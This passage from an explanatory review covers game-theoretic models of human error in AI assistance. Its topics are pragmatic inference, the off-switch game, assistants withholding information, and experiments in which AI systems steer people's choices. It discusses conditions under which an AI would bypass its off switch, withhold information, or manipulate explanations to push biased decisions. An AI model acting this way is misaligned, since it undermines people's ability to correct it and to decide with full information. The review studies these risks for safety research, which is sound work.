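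A literal human who wants the wide shape always places a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape is equally happy to start at the side or on top. If the robot's starting probability for the wide shape is b, a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

For b = 0.25 this is 0.4, so the literal robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability and puts the last block on top. If the human places a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that the human wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. The human therefore has no move that leads to the wide shape whenever b is below 1/3. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because 2b / (1 + b) is the limit for a human who never makes mistakes.

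One further round of reasoning removes this ceiling. A pedagogic human imagines a literal robot that sometimes errs. With λ = 1, that robot would follow a block at the side with another one 40% of the time. If each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1, the human's first move has these expected payoffs:

| | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| **Human wants the wide shape** | 0.80 | −0.24 |
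| **Human wants the tall shape** | 1.20 | 1.76 |

The best move is now different for each shape, so a pragmatic robot can treat a block at the side as a request for the wide shape, however unlikely it had thought that shape was.

Lazarski and Fisac proved that this single round gives the best possible result in what they call action-separable games. In these games, each goal has signalling moves that a pedagogic human would choose only for that goal, and signalling doesn't reduce what the team can achieve. The proof also requires both players to be almost perfectly rational. They checked the result only by computation, with no human participants.

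The signal works only if the human imagines a literal robot that makes mistakes. If the imagined robot never erred, it would complete the tall shape whatever the human did, and the human would have no reason to prefer either move. The human must also be precise enough to act on the difference that the robot's mistakes create between the moves. With b = 0.25, the payoffs above and a λ of 1 for the imagined robot, the pragmatic robot builds the wide shape after a block at the side only if it assumes that the human's λ is above about 1.65. If the imagined robot's λ is 10, this threshold rises to about 30.

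### What each side assumes about people

Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. The block game shows how far this is true. Suppose a quarter of users want the wide shape, and every user is either perfectly literal or perfectly pedagogic. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

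| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal human** | 75% | 62.5% |
| **Pedagogic human** | 75% | 100% |

The literal robot succeeds 75% of the time, but everyone who wants the wide shape gets the wrong one. The pragmatic robot helps all of these users, including the literal ones, because they too place a block at the side. It fails only with literal users who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side. It does better overall than the literal robot if more than a third of users are pedagogic, and at the 70% that Milli and Dragan found, it would succeed 89% of the time.

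That 70% doesn't carry over easily. The people in the gridworld were told to teach and offered a bonus for doing it well. Even with them, the pragmatic robot had no advantage, because those who did teach didn't follow the assumed code closely enough. In the block game, a person would have to realize that starting at the side, which is a good way to build the tall shape, now means something else.

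The literal robot's failure also depends on the human having only one move and no way to object. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant to respond to a simulated player who considers the goal and the current state of the building, but not the assistant's beliefs. When the assistant built a wall too high, the player broke one block, and the assistant removed the remaining extra height. Even if a player breaks a block only to fix the wall, the action shows the assistant how high the wall should be. Real players rated this assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human.

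### Teaching a machine that responds

In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020), 48 people taught patterns to two robots that displayed a new guess after every hint, whereas the people in the gridworld never saw what anyone had learned from them. Each pattern filled a seven-by-seven grid, and each hint revealed one symbol. The literal robot guessed any pattern that fitted the symbols so far, while the pragmatic robot also considered why someone would have chosen those symbols.

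People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier. Some noticed that they could mark only the corners of a shape and the pragmatic robot would infer its size, whereas the literal robot needed extra symbols to show where the shape ended. In two later studies, people taught a computer rules for matching text. In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023), 30 participants needed significantly fewer examples with a pragmatic program, and *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024) also reports a higher success rate.

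These results don't contradict Milli and Dragan's, because the tasks were more favourable to a pragmatic machine. Everyone was deliberately communicating, and a misunderstanding required only one more hint. People could also learn the robot's code by watching its guesses, and Pu and colleagues found that people needed fewer symbols as they went on.

How much reasoning to assume also depends on the kind of message. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) compared literal and pragmatic interpretations of 2,772 messages people wrote to guide a learner. Pragmatic interpretation helped a lot with instructions, which say what to do but not why. It slightly reduced the learner's rewards when people described what things were worth, since the literal meaning of a description already contains that information.

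People don't always infer a speaker's intentions from a message. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, studied games in which a speaker picks one word to identify an object. Speakers chose informative words, but listeners who played only once rarely took this into account. A model of a literal listener predicted their choices as well as a model of a pragmatic listener did.

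An assistant doesn't have to commit to one assumption. In simulations from *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a pragmatic listener did worse than a literal one when it overestimated how far ahead the speaker was thinking. A pragmatic listener that was unsure about this drew more cautious conclusions and didn't do worse than the literal one. Milli and Dragan's mixed model brought no such benefit with real demonstrations, so being uncertain may not be enough if the assistant considers the wrong set of models.

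The assistant can also ask what the person means. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this with two simulated speakers who gave building instructions that sometimes left out a block's colour or the number of blocks. The builder could always fill the gap from context with the first speaker, but with the second the obvious guess was right in only 4 of 12 cases. The builder gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking a question, so asking was worthwhile whenever the builder was less than 75% sure. The best strategy was to guess with the first speaker and ask the second.

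Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reported less confidence with the unreliable speaker, as people had in an earlier experiment, but they didn't use that difference in confidence to decide when to ask. Depending on the model, they either asked both speakers too often or guessed when they should have asked. All three models now have successors, which may do better.

### An experiment that could decide

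No study has yet compared the literal and pragmatic robots in the disputed situation, where people pursue their own goal and the robot learns from what they do. Milli and Dragan used recorded demonstrations, so people couldn't react to the robot, and in Pu and colleagues' study, participants' only task was to communicate. A better test would randomly assign people to a literal or a pragmatic assistant in a building game like Lazarski and Fisac's, with a real penalty for finishing the wrong shape. Only some participants would know that the assistant was learning from them, and the shape they wanted would sometimes be one to which the assistant assigned a low probability.

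If Milli and Dragan are right, the pragmatic assistant should do worse in the first few rounds, especially with people who don't know that it is learning. If Lazarski and Fisac are right, it should do better when people want the unlikely shape, and its advantage should grow as they learn how it interprets their moves. Both predictions could be true, in which case an assistant should start by interpreting people literally and switch to the pragmatic interpretation only once their choices show that they have learned how it works.

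## Do human errors weaken an AI's reasons to defer to people and inform them?

Human errors can weaken an AI's reasons to defer to people and to inform them. An AI that has the same goals as its user loses nothing by accepting corrections if the user never makes mistakes. If it expects mistakes, it may do better by acting without asking, and sometimes by telling the user less.

### The off-switch game

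Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question of deference to a small assistance game. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U exactly. Both receive the same payoff, and the robot moves first:

- It can **act** at once and bypass the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can **switch itself off**, for a payoff of 0.
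- It can **defer** by proposing the action and waiting. The human, who knows U, then either permits the action, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

A human who judges perfectly permits the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring to this human therefore gives the same result as acting when U is positive and a better result when U is negative, and it never does worse than switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly the best option, however confident the robot is that the action is good.

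Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. Deferring to a human who judges perfectly is worth 0.9, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

### Adding errors

Now let the human follow the logit rule. The right decision is always better than the wrong one by 1, so the human decides correctly with probability

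s = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ)).

Good actions add 0.9s to the expected value of deferring, and bad actions that the human permits subtract 0.1(1 − s), for a total of s − 0.1. Acting without asking is worth 0.8, so deferring does at least as well only if s is at least 0.9, which requires a λ of at least ln 9, or about 2.2. When s is exactly 0.9, out of 100 proposals the human stops nine of the ten bad ones but also nine of the 90 good ones, so the gains and losses cancel.

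The same calculation works for other levels of confidence. If the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, acting is worth 2p − 1 and deferring is worth s + p − 1. The human has to be right at least as often as the robot would be if it always went ahead:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | λ the human needs |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
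| 100% | Infinite |

The last row matches a result that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved: a robot that is certain of U has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational human. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

σ² × (average slope of the human's permission probability) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

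The slope measures how quickly permission becomes more likely as U rises. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on U, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if its off switch were pressed at random.

A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving well, so an off switch within the toddler's reach would make the trip more dangerous.

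Higher stakes favour deference under the logit rule. Suppose the robot is 90% confident that its action is good. If a bad action has a payoff of −5 instead of −1, the λ needed to justify deference falls from 2.2 to about 0.26. A human with that lower λ permits only 56% of good actions but stops 79% of bad ones, and stopping bad actions now matters more. However, the experiments on payoff size found that people's errors don't fall with the stakes as the logit rule predicts, so a robot that relied on this calculation could overrate people's judgement in dangerous situations.

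### When the robot's estimates are wrong

All these thresholds depend on the robot's estimates of U and λ. People need the off switch most when the robot has misjudged something, and the robot may then use the same misjudgement to decide whether to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot overconfident about the value of its actions will be hard to correct. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same danger in a robot that is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational.

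A robot can also underrate the human because its own goals are wrong. Suppose it rates 100 proposed actions as good, and its user stops 20 of them. The robot concludes that the user is right only 80% of the time, which implies a λ of about 1.4, and that it would do better not to ask. But suppose 15 of those 20 actions would have done harm of a kind that the robot's reward function leaves out. The user then made five mistakes, not 20. If each good action is worth +1 and each bad one −1, the results are:

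| | Robot's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on all 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Deferring on all 100 | 80 | 80 |

The robot has treated the user's corrections as evidence that the user is unreliable. An AI can make the same mistake when it infers goals, by confusing human errors with preferences missing from its model, but here the mistake also stops the user from correcting the robot.

A robot that overrates people may defer when it shouldn't. In the original example, if the robot treats a human who is right 80% of the time as perfect, it defers and earns 0.7 instead of 0.8. Designers could also encourage deference by making the robot less certain of U than the evidence justifies. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra deference reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose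 from.

These calculations also assume that the human knows U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that the AI has new reasons to disable its off switch when the human may not see everything relevant. The AI could address this by telling people more, but their errors can give it a reason not to.

### Why an assistant might withhold information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that share their user's goals exactly. By its definition, an assistant interferes with observations if it leaves the user with less information than another action with the same effects would.

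In the paper's main example of human error, a user chooses between two settings for a command. One setting is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which identifies the better setting and how much better it is, or a summary, which identifies only the better setting. With the summary, the user expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average.

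A perfect user would pick the better setting with either document and earn 4 on average. A user who follows the logit rule with λ = 1 makes mistakes at different rates:

| What the user reads | Difference in payoff | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 0.1% |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 27% |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% |

With the manual, the user earns 3.862 on average:

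½ × 7 × 0.999 + ½ × 1 × 0.731.

With the summary, the user earns 4 × 0.982 = 3.928. The summary causes a few more mistakes when the difference is large, which lowers the payoff by about 0.06, but it prevents many more mistakes when the difference is small, which raises it by about 0.13. Emmons and colleagues proved that for every λ above 0, there is a game in which the best assistant withholds information for this reason, even though neither side has private information.

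They suggest that people are more likely to misinterpret the manual because it is more complicated, but the formula doesn't include complexity. The manual's user makes more mistakes because they learn that the choice sometimes hardly matters, which they wouldn't learn from the summary.

The summary therefore helps if people make errors because they misperceive payoffs. But if they make errors because they are saving effort, as in the other derivation of the logit rule, their score includes entropy, and the manual scores 4.16 and the summary 4.02. The user of the summary puts effort into choices that aren't worth it. On this interpretation, extra information can never lower the user's score, whatever λ is. An assistant can't tell from people's choices alone which interpretation is right.

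The assistant also needs a good estimate of λ:

| λ | Average payoff with the manual | Average payoff with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.709 | 3.523 |
| 1 | 3.862 | 3.928 |
| 2 | 3.940 | 3.999 |

Below a λ of about 0.77, the user does better with the manual. In this example, the least reliable users are the ones who need to know when a choice matters. If an assistant assumes λ = 1 for a user whose λ is 0.5, it withholds the manual expecting the user to gain 0.07, but the user loses 0.19. Emmons and colleagues proved that in any single decision, extra information doesn't hurt if λ is low enough. At high λ, the information helps if it can change which option looks best, but withholding it is better if it only shows how much better the best option is.

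### When withholding helps and when it takes over

One test is whether a person who saw everything and made no mistakes would still choose the option the assistant is steering them towards. The summary passes because the same setting is better in both documents. It would fail if the manual also mentioned a side effect that mattered to this user and the assistant didn't know it mattered.

A simulation by Emmons and colleagues shows how an assistant that withholds options can end up controlling the user's choice. A user picks one of five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The user sees the first number for every product, while the assistant sees the second number for two of them and can hide products from the user. When the user chose almost at random (λ = 0.01), the assistant did best by hiding four products, which left the user no choice. The remaining product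 is worth about 1.21 on average, compared with 1 for a random choice. But a user who reliably picked the product with the highest visible number would get about 1.33 on average with nothing hidden. An assistant that underrated such a user would replace the user's better decision with its own.

The assistant may have other reasons to interfere. It might hide software versions that it knows won't work on the user's machine, or misrepresent the available computers to learn which kind the user prefers. The first seems harmless, but the second misleads the user, even though it serves the user's goals. Emmons and colleagues proved that neither is necessary if the user and the assistant can communicate freely and interpret each other correctly. An assistant that can say which versions work, or ask which computer the user wants, should do that instead.

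Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about what is missing. But few real users know how their assistant decides what to leave out. The researchers suggest that future systems could disclose when they withhold information and let users override that choice. An assistant that summarizes a manual leaves the user in control if it links to the manual instead of presenting the summary as the whole text.

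### Experiments on steering people's choices

The assistants in these models share the user's goals. A system with different goals can use a model of human error to steer people, much as a first mover can exploit a follower's mistakes. Experiments have tested such steering on people, mostly in simple tasks with small payments.

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate people's choices, then trained a second system to influence the network's choices. They tested the second system on 157 new people, who chose repeatedly between two options. Both options had the same number of rewards, but the system controlled when the rewards appeared. People chose the system's target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. In a second task, which required people to respond to some symbols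 and ignore others, a similar system raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7.

Steering worked better with a more accurate model of people. The system trained on human data steered the imitation network to the target 76% of the time, compared with 58% for a system trained against a standard learning algorithm. The effect on people also depended on the system's goal. In a game about trust and repayment, the researchers used the same model of people to train one system to earn as much as possible and another to make both sides' earnings more equal. Each system moved people's behaviour towards its goal.

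Algorithms can also produce such effects without a learned model. In a later competition with a similar two-option task and 3,521 participants, the algorithm with the strongest effect used a psychological principle, people's attraction to regular patterns. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that people chose the algorithm's target 69.8% of the time, a large effect (Cohen's d = 1.16, so the average shift was slightly larger than the typical spread between people). Participants with little preference for either side collected 28 rewards on average, while the others collected 24.6. However, *Towards Choice Engineering* (2025), a conference abstract about a competition of this kind, concludes that designs based on quantitative models were the most effective. The two accounts may be comparing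 different groups of entries, since the competition had separate tracks for algorithms that reacted to people's choices and those that didn't.

In both studies, the two options offered equal rewards, so people had no strong reason to resist being steered toward one of them. Steering someone away from an option they clearly prefer is probably harder.

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin used tasks closer to real work, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend or judging whether a text was toxic. People received an AI's recommendation with an explanation of which features had influenced it. The researchers trained models of how people responded, then altered the explanations to push people towards chosen decisions, while ensuring the explanations still supported the AI's recommendations.

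When the aim was to increase bias against particular groups, decisions became significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. When the aim was to help people judge when to trust the AI, accuracy improved significantly in three of the four. The models of people predicted only 65–79% of decisions correctly, so even a rough model can be enough to influence people.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the ordinary ones. They might have noticed more if the researchers had warned them, but real users would rarely get a warning. *Attractor Inversion* proposes an audit that would detect covert steering from the pattern of rewards a system gives its users, so it wouldn't depend on people noticing the steering.

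### A better description with worse incentives

An AI that allows for human error models people more accurately, but two useful guarantees no longer hold. If it assumed perfect judgement, it would always be willing to defer in the off-switch game, and it would gain nothing by hiding the manual, since the user would pick the better setting anyway. With quantal response, whether to defer and whether to hide the manual both depend on λ, which researchers have found hard to estimate and harder to carry over from one task to another.

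The less accurate model can also lead to worse decisions. In the original off-switch example, an AI that treats a human with λ = 1 as perfect defers, and its expected payoff is 0.63 instead of the 0.8 it would get by acting. It loses this 0.17 only if it is right that 90% of its actions are good. If only 60% are good, deferring yields 0.33 and acting yields 0.2, so the AI that wrongly treats the human as perfect does better than one that models the human's errors correctly but still believes the 90% figure.
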